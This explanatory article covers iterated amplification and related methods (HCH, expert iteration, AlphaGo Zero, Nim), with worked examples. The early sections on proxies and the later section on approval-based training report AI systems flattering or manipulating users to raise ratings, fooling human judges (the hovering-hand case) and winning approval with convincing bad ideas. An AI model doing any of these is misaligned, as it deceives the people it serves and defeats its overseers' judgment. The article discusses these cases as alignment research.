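# Iterated amplification: training AI on hard tasks by building up from easy ones

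## What problem is iterated amplification meant to solve?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that nobody can do or grade as a whole. Machine learning needs a usable measure of how good a model's output is, and the method is meant to supply one for the many hard real-world tasks that lack it. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained on the combined answer, which makes it better at helping with even harder questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in blog posts between 2014 and 2017, and in 2018 published the first experiments on it with two co-authors at OpenAI.

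### Training signals

Training changes a model in many small steps, each of which depends on a training signal, meaning some information about how good the current output is. The signal can be a correct answer, a score or a human judgment. Machine learning theory mostly takes it as given, but in practice somebody has to produce it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, starts from that fact. Without a signal, a model cannot learn the task, and with the wrong signal it may learn unintended and sometimes dangerous behavior.

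In supervised learning, the training signal comes from labels, which are correct answers to example inputs. An image classifier trains on photographs that people have tagged "cat" or "dog", and after each wrong guess, training adjusts the model slightly toward the right answer. Language models also go through a stage of supervised learning. OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), describes fine-tuning its models on a broad set of ideal responses.

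In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Nobody supplies the right answer; a Go program, for example, can learn just from whether it won.

Learning from human feedback is reinforcement learning with a person's judgment in place of a score. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robot movement. People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since used the technique to train their chatbots.

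With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output instead of a person. For example, it may run the model's code against a set of tests, or compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The reward depends on whether the output passes the check.

All of these techniques assume that a person or a program can tell good output from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by whether that assumption holds. For some tasks a program can compute the signal. For others a person can give it, by demonstrating the task or by judging an attempt. The remaining tasks are what they call "beyond human scale". Their examples cover both ways of training:

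| | A program can compute the signal | A person can give the signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018, most machine learning involved image classification and similar labelling, or games and other tasks with a scripted reward. Reinforcement learning from human judgment, for tasks such as driving, was only starting. It has since become routine, and verifiable rewards now allow much of mathematics and programming to be scored automatically. Neither change provides a training signal for designing a transit plan.

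A single person can't design a city's transit system, or take in enough of the relevant information to judge someone else's design. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy, frontier science and the security of a large computer network as other examples of such tasks. Waiting to see how well each design works would take too long, because they put the delay for a new data point about transit systems at ten years, and training needs a great many data points.

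### Why an easy proxy goes wrong

When the training signal for a goal is missing, the usual workaround is to train on something easier to measure that tends to go along with that goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction. It is easy to collect and may well be a good proxy for a product's long-term benefit to society, which is very complicated to measure. They worry that an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

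This is an instance of Goodhart's Law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Across the answers a model ordinarily gives, satisfaction and benefit are correlated, because people mostly like being helped. But training on satisfaction favours whatever raises the rating, which includes flattery and hiding mistakes as well as helping people. A little training may teach the model mostly the helpful ways to raise it. As training optimises harder for the rating, the model learns more of the other ways, and the correlation that made satisfaction look like a sensible target breaks down.

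In 2018 this was mostly a prediction about satisfaction ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested something close to it. The researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models developed harmful behaviour targeted at users. The researchers had combined two well-established training techniques in what they considered the most natural way, and they expected that any company interested in optimizing user feedback could do the same or already had. They offered the result as evidence against doing so. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real ones.

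A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably an improvement, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy and takes longer to measure.

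The episode is suggestive evidence for the 2018 argument, but a rather mild case. Button presses were one reward among several, and the update lasted only days because people can recognise flattery. Cases where the judge cannot see the fault are more troubling. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a well-known example in which a system whose task was to grasp a ball learned to hover a simulated hand in front of it, which looked like grasping to the people giving feedback. Their judgment had become a proxy for success at the task. Anyone judging a transit plan or the defence of a large network is in roughly the same position.

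### The proposal and its two assumptions

In *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019; first posted in October 2016), Christiano considered the obvious ways to specify what a powerful AI system should do and found none satisfactory. Imitating people limits the system to human ability, and rewarding actions that look good to people limits it to human judgment. Simple goals, such as minimizing the probability that a bridge falls down, leave out nearly everything else people care about, and specifying all of it would be a massive project. Christiano thought the most plausible alternative to amplification was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, but that it still faced hard philosophical problems.

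The post suggests looking for a procedure that turns any given system into a better one, instead of trying to define a good system. Its example is a question-answering system that cannot work out on its own whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks the system how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). Using only the system's answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

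Iterated amplification turns this into a training method. An overseer, H, takes a question that is too hard for the current model, X, and splits it into subquestions that help to answer it (decomposition). Copies of X answer the subquestions, and H combines their answers. H and the copies together form the amplified system, written Amplify^H(X), which is slower than X alone but, if things go well, better. Distillation then trains X to give the amplified system's answers directly. Each round consists of amplification followed by distillation, and the next round starts with a more capable X, so H can take on harder questions.

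Iterated amplification doesn't use an outside score at any point. The standard for a good answer depends on how the overseer splits questions and combines the answers, which involves value judgments as well as facts. For example, someone comparing two transit designs has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh benefits against costs. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these judgments as it becomes competent, so that nobody has to write them down first as a reward function.

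OpenAI states two assumptions behind all this and illustrates them with network security:

- A person who is given a piece of the task can identify clear smaller parts that make it up. "Defend a collection of servers and routers" becomes a question about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and one about how the two kinds of attack might interact.
- A person can do very small instances of the task, such as deciding whether one particular line in a log file is suspicious.

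The method resembles a proof by induction. It starts from small tasks, and splitting harder tasks into easier ones carries the training signal up to each new level of difficulty. An analyst can presumably judge a log line, but it is much less clear whether people can split the defence of a network, or a decision about economic policy, into questions that small. Most of the dispute about the method is over this. According to the 2018 paper, each step needs only a small improvement. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, their combined answer is still worth training on.

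A *weak signal* is a training signal that exists only for small, easy pieces of a task, like the analyst's verdicts on single log lines. A *stronger signal* is a set of labels for a harder task, made by combining the model's answers to easier ones. "Weak" and "stronger" describe how hard a task the signal covers, not how accurate the signal is. The analyst may be right about almost every line, but the signal is still weak because those verdicts alone aren't enough to train a model to defend the whole network. A stronger signal may well contain more mistakes than the weak one it was built from, because it depends on answers from a model that is still learning.

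The words have a different sense in research on "weak-to-strong generalization", where a less capable model supervises a more capable one. In the experiment that BlueDot Impact describes, the small language model GPT-2 labels true-or-false questions and gets many of them wrong. A base model the size of GPT-4 then trains on those labels and becomes considerably more accurate than GPT-2. The weak supervisor in this experiment labels the whole task badly, whereas the overseer in iterated amplification starts with pieces small enough to label well.

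### From bootstrapping to IDA

The idea began as an answer to the question of where to find a very smart overseer for a system that works best under one. In December 2014 Christiano suggested bootstrapping, in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on up to the limit of the available technology. In January 2016 Christiano described the ideal version, in which a person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named it HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

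An explicit training scheme called ALBA followed, and in March 2017 Christiano restated the strategy behind it in more general terms. The strategy combined amplification with a reward learned from the overseer's judgments and with training meant to keep the model harmless on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano called the scheme extremely incomplete, but estimated the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

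The scheme's name changed over time. Christiano had dropped "bootstrapping" by the time of *Capability amplification*, because people already used the word for many other things. In October 2017, shortly after DeepMind presented its Go program AlphaGo Zero, Christiano pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the program already learned in a similar loop, and wrote of "iterated capability amplification". A guest post summarizing the scheme called it "iterated distillation and amplification", after the two halves of a round, and the abbreviation IDA caught on. People now use the term loosely, sometimes for almost any system that splits a task into parts and learns from the result.

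OpenAI published its post about iterated amplification on 22 October 2018, alongside the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei. The experiments covered five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program replacing the human overseer, and OpenAI described the idea as being in its very early stages. A few weeks later, in the preface to a collected edition of the blog posts, Christiano called iterated amplification "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but also the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning systems with human interests.

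## How does training on easy questions produce labels for harder ones?

One of the five problems in Christiano and colleagues' experiments is easy enough to work by hand. It uses permutations, which are rules for reshuffling a set of items. For example, a permutation s of the numbers 1 to 5 might send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 back to 1. Computing s^7(1) means finding where 1 ends up after seven applications of s. In the experiments, the permutations had up to 64 items, and the number of applications (the power) ran from 2 to 63.

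The overseer, H, knows two rules, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

- s^(2n)(x) = s^n(s^n(x))
- s^(2n+1)(x) = s(s^n(s^n(x)))

H can also look up a single application of s, such as s(3). A lookup like this is a *primitive question*, one simple enough to answer correctly without the model.

Seven is odd, so the second rule applies with n = 3 and turns s^7(1) into s(s^3(s^3(1))). H works from the inside out:

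1. H asks the model, X, for s^3(1). The path is 1→3→5→2, so a correct X answers 2.
2. H asks X for s^3(2). The path is 2→4→1→3, so a correct X answers 3.
3. H looks up s(3), which is 5.

H's answer is therefore s^7(1) = 5, which X can now train on as a label. Applying s seven times in a row also gives 5, but H only had to know how to build a seventh power from third powers.

X must already be good at third powers for this to work. Powers 2 and 3 need nothing except lookups, since s^3(1) is just s(s(s(1))), so H can label them while X is still useless. Each round of labelling and training then roughly doubles the highest power that X can handle:

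| Round | Powers that H can now label | What H relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | Lookups only |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | X's answers for powers 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | X's answers for powers 4 to 7 |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | X's answers for powers 8 to 15 |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | X's answers for powers 16 to 31 |

The rounds simplify what happened in the experiments, where X trained on all the powers at once. X began by answering at random, so the early labels for high powers were useless. The table shows the order in which the labels become good.

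### Four processes in parallel

The questions come from a distribution, D, which determines how often each question turns up in training. The 2018 algorithm runs four processes at the same time:

1. The program draws a question Q from D, and H answers it with the help of X. H poses a subquestion Q1 and gets X's answer A1, then poses Q2, and so on for a fixed number k of subquestions, before giving a final answer A. The program saves all of this as a transcript, (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A).
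2. A second model, H', trains on the transcripts to predict what H does, which means predicting each subquestion and the final answer.
3. The program draws many more questions from D and answers them in the same way, but with H' in place of H. It keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning.

In the example above, the transcript would contain the question s^7(1), then the subquestion s^3(1) with its answer 2, then s^3(2) with its answer 3, then s(3) with its answer 5, and finally the answer 5 to the original question. From this transcript, H' learns to ask s^3(1) first when given s^7(1), and to ask s^3(2) after receiving the answer 2. X produces the answer 2, so H' does not learn to do that. X trains only on the original question, s^7(1), and its final answer, 5.

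H' saves the overseer's time, because training X takes far more labels than a person could help to make. Christiano and colleagues expected H' to need much less data than learning the whole task would, since it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, mentions another way to save the overseer's time, in which X itself plays the person's part for a fixed share of the time, or more often when it is confident.

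H' needs continual retraining because H's next step depends on X's latest answers, and X keeps changing. In the experiments, H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Early transcripts would mostly show H responding to nonsense, so an H' trained only on them would have few examples of how H uses good subanswers. This matters more for a human overseer than for a program that applies two rules. Someone comparing transit designs, for example, would presumably ask different questions after a worrying estimate of construction costs than after a reassuring one.

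Only X sees the whole permutation; H and H' never do, and H learns about it only through lookups and X's answers. The same arrangement is supposed to let a person oversee questions about material too long to read, such as what the largest risks in a hundred-page design document are. The person would split the question into questions about smaller and smaller parts of the document, until each depended on an isolated fact. X also processes the long input once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster in the experiments.

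### Why D has to contain the subquestions

D has to include the questions of interest, their subquestions, and so on down to the ones that H can answer with lookups alone. Suppose D contained only powers from 32 to 63. To label s^63(x), H would ask X for s^31(x). X has never trained on a 31st power, so it would guess, H would combine two bad guesses into a label, and X would train on that label. More training would not help, because the easy questions that X needs to start from would never come up.

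Christiano and colleagues had the program choose each power by first picking the position of its leading binary digit, which makes each of the five bands in the table equally likely. Drawing powers evenly from 2 to 63 would have made more than half of them 32 or higher and only about 3% of them 2 or 3. The method also fits the splitting rules, because halving a power and dropping any remainder removes its last binary digit, so questions spread evenly over one band lead to subquestions spread evenly over the band below.

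They could set D up this way because their overseer was a program whose subquestions they knew in advance. For a real task, they say, the designer might start with only the questions that people care about and would have to construct a suitable D from them. Comparing two transit designs, for example, might lead to questions about how often each system will be out of service or about interest rates on the city's debt. The designer can't just add every question that might come up, because D also determines how the model divides its limited capacity between questions.

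### Why an averaged copy answers the subquestions

X helps make its own labels, so the labels change whenever X does, whereas in ordinary supervised learning they stay fixed. A batch of training examples that happens to make X worse at third powers also corrupts the labels for sixth and seventh powers, and training on those labels can make X even worse.

To damp this, the experiments used an averaged copy of X to answer subquestions, rather than the latest version. The copy's parameters were a running average over roughly the last 1,000 batches, a technique called Polyak averaging, so one bad batch barely affected the labels. Early tests suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning. The averaged copy is similar to the target network in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network also trains on targets computed from its own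 predictions.

Averaging only helps with intermittent mistakes. If X consistently gives 1 instead of 3 for s^3(2), H looks up s(1) and records 3 as the answer to s^7(1), and the averaged copy makes the same mistake.

### Why not split all the way down?

H could apply the two rules without a trained model until only lookups remained. Each question leads to two more about roughly half the power, so s^63(x) requires two questions about 31st powers, four about 15th powers, eight about seventh powers and sixteen about third powers. Including the original, that makes 31 questions, and answering them takes 63 lookups, as many as applying s 63 times. A computer can easily do that, but the number of questions multiplies at every level, and most tasks would need more than two subquestions at a time. With ten subquestions per question and ten levels, the total exceeds ten billion.

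Distillation avoids building this tree. Once X can answer questions about 31st powers directly, a label for s^63(x) takes two questions to X and one lookup. The label depends on everything X learned in earlier rounds, but H splits a question only once. Across the five problems in the 2018 paper, making a label took three to ten calls each to X and H'. X trained on each label about ten times, so making a label took about as much computation as training on it. The total computation per question was about twice that of supervised learning with ready-made labels.

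The saving depends on whether X can learn to do in one step what would otherwise take many. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, warn that an exponentially large tree of calls can't in general be compressed into a single call. Their example is multiplication. An overseer can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single digits and multiplications by ten remain, without losing accuracy. But a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers, so the method can still fail at distillation.

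An approximation may be good enough, as it is for programs that play Go. Evans and colleagues also suggest keeping the slow amplified system for questions on which the fast model is unreliable. This takes more computation than using the fast model alone, but much less than building the whole tree.

### The trained model need not follow the overseer's steps

After training, the system no longer uses the splitting rules. X receives a permutation and the question s^7(1), and outputs 5. It may or may not compute s^3(1) as an intermediate step.

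This permutation returns every number to its starting place after five applications, so seven applications have the same effect as two, and 63 have the same effect as three. A network that learned to use cycle lengths could match all of H's answers with this quicker method, which H never demonstrated.

Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important. Interesting problems can often be divided into pieces, but solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than solving the problem as a whole. If X always had to follow the overseer's division, it would have the same inefficiency.

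The freedom also makes the model's reasoning harder to check. A person can read a transcript of how the amplified system arrived at a label and look for mistakes, but the transcript does not show how X arrives at the same answer after training. Someone who approves of every step in the transcripts has approved only the labels, and still has to check separately whether X behaves well on questions unlike those it trained on.

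### HCH as the limit

If X learned to imitate the amplified system perfectly, training would have nothing left to correct, and X would satisfy X = Amplify^H(X). Repeatedly substituting Amplify^H(X) for X gives HCH, the endless chain of people consulting copies of themselves.

Christiano's original post, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016), defines HCH through a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. According to Hubinger, training by imitation reaches HCH exactly only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real X is at best an approximation of HCH. For the permutation problem, HCH would be a tree of overseers who each apply the two rules, and it would always be right. It is much harder to know whether a tree of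 people would reason well about economic policy.

The definition can also allow more than one answer. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats whatever comes back. A machine that always answers "7" then fits the definition, because Hugh with that machine would also always answer "7". The same is true for any other fixed answer. The permutation rules avoid this because each one at least halves the power, so the questions soon reduce to lookups. Nothing guarantees this when people ask questions in ordinary language. When a reader raised the problem of multiple solutions, paulfchristiano agreed that HCH isn't unique unless the chain of questions ends, and added that ruling out a bad solution takes deliberate work.

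### Rewards instead of answers to copy

The amplified system can also train X by judging its answers. X proposes an answer, H evaluates it with help from copies of X, and the evaluation becomes a reward for reinforcement learning. The 2018 experiments used only imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. Hubinger calls the two variants *imitative amplification* and *approval-based amplification*.

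Rewarding approval instead of imitation makes little difference for s^7(1), because H would ask the same subquestions, arrive at 5 and reward X for having said 5. It matters more for a transit plan, because people may well recognise a good plan that they could not have drawn up. Rewarding approval lets X search for such plans, whereas imitation only teaches it the plans that H and its helpers produce. Hubinger thinks approval may also be a richer training signal than a measure of how closely X has copied an answer.

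Christiano's 2016 post already described both variants as practical approximations to HCH. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm itself. In the other, it searches for the output that a person with the same help would rate most highly. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm it is built on. Christiano suspected that the version based on ratings could probably match the algorithm's full ability, but that the predictive version probably could not.

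However, training on approval does not generally lead to HCH, even in the limit. HCH consists entirely of people. In the approval-based version, Hubinger points out, each person judges with the help of an earlier model, which was itself trained to win the approval of a person helped by a still earlier model. Any of these models might learn to win approval with bad ideas that sound convincing. People would notice if the ideas failed quickly, but a bad transit plan might take years to fail, and until then approval-based training could look better than it was.

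Hubinger notes that the limit is HCH again if H works out an answer before seeing X's, and then rewards X according to how close the two answers are. This removes X's incentive to be persuasive, but H also no longer rewards X for plans that H would not have thought of.

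## How does the same loop work in board games?

AlphaGo Zero, the best-known program that learns in a similar loop, started from random play and reached a superhuman level at Go. The loop is easiest to follow in a game small enough to solve on paper.

### A game with stones

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. At the start, only the empty pile has a label. It is a loss for the player whose turn it is, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. Two rules then label larger piles. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one.

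Each round looks one move ahead and relies on the labels from earlier rounds:

1. With 1, 2 or 3 stones, the player can take them all and leave zero, so these are wins.
2. With 4 stones, the player has to leave 3, 2 or 1, which are all wins for the opponent, so 4 is a loss.
3. With 5, 6 or 7 stones, the player can leave 4, so these are wins.
4. With 8 stones, the player has to leave 7, 6 or 5, so 8 is a loss.

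Looking ahead corresponds to amplification, and storing the result corresponds to distillation. There are 223,317 ways to play out a game that starts with 21 stones, but a player who already has labels for 18, 19 and 20 stones only needs to compare three moves.

A lookup table of labels only covers piles up to the largest one the rounds have reached. A learner that notices that the losses so far (0, 4 and 8) are multiples of four can label 400 as a loss straight away. It can also win from any pile that isn't a multiple of four by leaving one that is.

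The labels up to 8 fit this pattern, but they also fit one in which the losing piles keep doubling, to 16, 32 and so on. A learner that settled on doubling would label 12 as a win. Another look ahead would correct it, since a player with 12 stones has to leave 11, 10 or 9, and the opponent can reduce any of these to 8.

Now suppose 4 is wrongly marked as a win at the start and nobody checks it again. A player with 5 stones has to leave 4, 3 or 2, which now all count as wins for the opponent, so 5 becomes a loss. With 6, 7 or 8 stones, the player can leave 5, so these become wins, and 9 becomes the next loss.

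| Stones left | Correct label | Label after the mistake about 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Win | Win |
| 4 | Loss | Win |
| 5 | Win | Loss |
| 6 to 7 | Win | Win |
| 8 | Loss | Win |
| 9 | Win | Loss |

From 4 stones upward, half of the labels are now wrong. The labels for 6 and 7 are still right, but they come with the wrong move. With 6 stones, the player takes one to leave 5, and the opponent wins by taking one more. The wrong labels are as regular as the right ones, so a learner may well extend them to every larger pile.

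In this game the mistake is easy to repair. Looking ahead from 4 again gives the correct label, because 1, 2 and 3 are still labelled as wins. Further rounds then correct the labels of the larger piles in order. Playing the game would also reveal the mistake, since a player who moves from 4 stones would keep losing to a competent opponent.

### Expert iteration in Hex

Most board games have far too many positions to store in a lookup table, so a neural network has to store what the search finds. Christiano and colleagues see all these methods as analogues of dynamic programming that use networks instead of lookup tables. Dynamic programming solves small problems first and reuses the stored answers in larger ones.

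Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced one such method under the name expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The "expert" is a tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, spends more of them on moves that have turned out well so far, and finally picks the move it has tried most often. The "apprentice" is a neural network that suggests moves without looking ahead. Each round has four steps:

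1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, with 10,000 simulations per move.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate the results of the searches.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to direct later searches toward promising moves.

Anthony and colleagues measured how much each half of the loop contributes. They trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, and it won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation had lost little or nothing. They then let the network guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. The network made searching about half as fast, but this offsets little of the gain, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original.

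The apprentice learns from how often the search tried each move, as well as which move it chose. When two moves are about equally good, training penalizes the apprentice only slightly for confusing them, so it can concentrate on the decisions that matter. A network trained this way predicted the search's moves no better than one trained only on the final choices, but it played somewhat better.

Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, even though the apprentices used no search. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 iterations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, though newer, stronger versions were not available for the comparison.

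### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same method and applied it to Go, using roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win from the current position.

Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. The search then turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. After the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a position if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts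 the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third term only discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ. Imitating π is the distillation step, and the updated network then makes the next searches stronger.

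AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a first run of about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games.

Silver and colleagues also tested the second network without search, having it play whichever move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program with five seconds of search per move. That is a gap of 2,130 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

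Even without search, the network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had a rating of 3,144 and had beaten the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. Distillation therefore stored much, but far from all, of what the searches had found.

### What the score can correct

The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, whatever the network predicted. If the network overrates a position, the program will tend to steer toward it and lose, and training on z then lowers the estimate. Game results also determined which version of the network produced the training games. Each new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

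However, a score doesn't guarantee that the loop finds every mistake. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program in the style of AlphaGo Zero on Nim, a relative of the stone game that uses several heaps. Players may take any number of stones from one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Nim has a simple exact solution. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of ones. Zhou and Riis could therefore check the program's judgments against the correct answers, which nobody can do for most positions in Go.

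The network learned to tell winning from losing positions about 90% of the time with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. Neural networks have trouble learning to tell whether a long string of digits contains an even number of ones, because changing any single digit reverses the answer. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables for the five-heap game, the program became about twice as accurate at choosing moves. So the pattern that would let a learner go beyond its labels, like the multiples of four in the stone game, may be hard for a network to find.

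The search didn't always make up for this. In one five-heap position, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the only winning move about nine times and still hadn't identified it as winning. The final score was available throughout, but it can only correct the program's estimate of a move if the program explores that move enough. Partly for this reason, AlphaGo Zero and the Nim program both added random noise to the network's suggestions during training.

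A program can also learn to beat its earlier versions without learning to judge positions well. The seven-heap program's rating against its predecessors rose for roughly the first 420 rounds of training, while its network remained almost unable to identify which side was winning. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which plays well from any position. A champion can steer the game toward positions it plays well. A model that helps an overseer probably needs to be closer to an expert, because the overseer chooses the subquestions and the model has less control over what it faces.

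### When there is no score

OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, and iterated amplification as building one from scratch. In Go, a better search wins more games. In iterated amplification, a good answer is defined only by how the overseer splits up the task and combines the results, and there is no outcome like a won game to check whether the overseer did this sensibly.

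Suppose the overseer in the stone game forgets that players may take three stones. Looking ahead with only the other two moves, the overseer labels a pile of 3 as a loss, 4 and 5 as wins, 6 as a loss, and every later multiple of three as a loss too. These labels are consistent with one another, so a model that learned them would agree with the amplified system on every pile, and further rounds would change nothing.

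The model would lose real games, though. With 4 stones it would take one, and the opponent would take the remaining three. A program that learned from real games could correct this mistake, but iterated amplification has no equivalent of playing the game. Likewise, an overseer who compared transit designs without asking about maintenance could train a model that consistently chose designs the city can't afford to maintain. The overseer or somebody else would have to notice the missing question to correct this.

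Christiano and colleagues point out that with an outside measure of quality, a human would not need to divide the task, because an AI could search for whatever scored best. AlphaGo Zero has such a measure, but iterated amplification is meant to work without one.

In *fig's shortform*, the forum user fig quotes Christiano calling AlphaGo Zero "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy". The program is good evidence that a network can learn from labels it helps to produce, starting from random behaviour, and that such training can be stable. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. But AlphaGo Zero's loop had a reliable score, so its success is little evidence about whether a human overseer's way of splitting and combining questions would keep improving the answers.

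Not every version of AlphaGo had this loop. As fig notes, AlphaGo Fan used tree search to choose its moves in play but not to train its networks. Companies also compare AlphaGo to language models trained on problems with checkable answers. That comparison is closer than the one to iterated amplification, because those models, like AlphaGo, have an outside score.

Another difficulty is that a Go program needs both capability and the right goal to win, while in other tasks a system can have one without the other. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people usually judge a Go program only by its ability to win, which doesn't distinguish the two, but thinks the analogy can be refined to do so. A rising Elo rating alone can't show that a model giving policy advice would keep to its overseer's aims as it became more capable.

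Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a second network, with the same design, to predict the moves of human experts. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Because Go has a clear winner, the games could show that AlphaGo Zero's departures from human play were improvements. If a model trained by iterated amplification recommended a transit design that experts would have rejected, there would be no equivalent way to test who was right.

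## How does it work for finding routes?

Finding the shortest route through a network was another of the five problems in the 2018 experiments. As in Go, a computer can easily check the result, but X never sees the correct answers during training. OpenAI says these problems have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". A standard algorithm visits every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on until it reaches the destination. H doesn't use this algorithm and only knows how to build a longer route out of a shorter one.

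The network is a directed graph, which is a set of points with one-way connections (edges) between some of them. If an edge leads from x to y, y is a neighbour of x. The length of a route is the number of edges in it.

### Two questions that depend on each other

For any points x and y, X learns to answer how far it is from x to y and what the first step on the way is. X receives the full list of edges, but H can ask only two kinds of primitive question: whether an edge leads from one given point to another, and what a random neighbour of a given point is.

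To find the distance from x to y, H follows these steps:

1. Look up whether an edge leads from x to y. If it does, answer 1.
2. Otherwise, ask X for the first step from x to y, and call it z.
3. Look up whether an edge leads from x to z. If not, answer "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, and call it d.
5. Answer d + 1.

The "?" keeps H from basing a label on an impossible route. An untrained X often outputs a first step that isn't a neighbour of x, and a single lookup is enough to detect this.

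To find the first step from x to y, H does the following:

1. Ask X for the first step from x to y, and call it z.
2. Get another candidate, w, by choosing at random between asking X the same question again and looking up a random neighbour of x.
3. Look up whether edges lead from x to z and from x to w.
4. If neither edge exists, answer with a random neighbour of x. If only one exists, answer with that candidate.
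5. If both exist, ask X how far each candidate is from y, and answer with the closer one.

The last step of the 2018 paper's listing contains a slip. H asks how far each candidate is "from z", but z is one of the candidates, so the comparison would ignore the destination, y. H should ask how far each one is from y.

The paper also defines the distance from a point to itself as the length of the shortest loop through it, instead of 0. Following the rule for first steps literally would then sometimes mean taking a detour instead of an edge that leads straight to the destination. In the example below, H always takes the direct edge when there is one.

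To answer the first-step question, H starts by asking X the same question. Repeatedly breaking this question into subquestions would therefore never end, whereas a question about a permutation soon reduces to lookups. H can still make progress because X always has some current answer, and H only has to find a better one.

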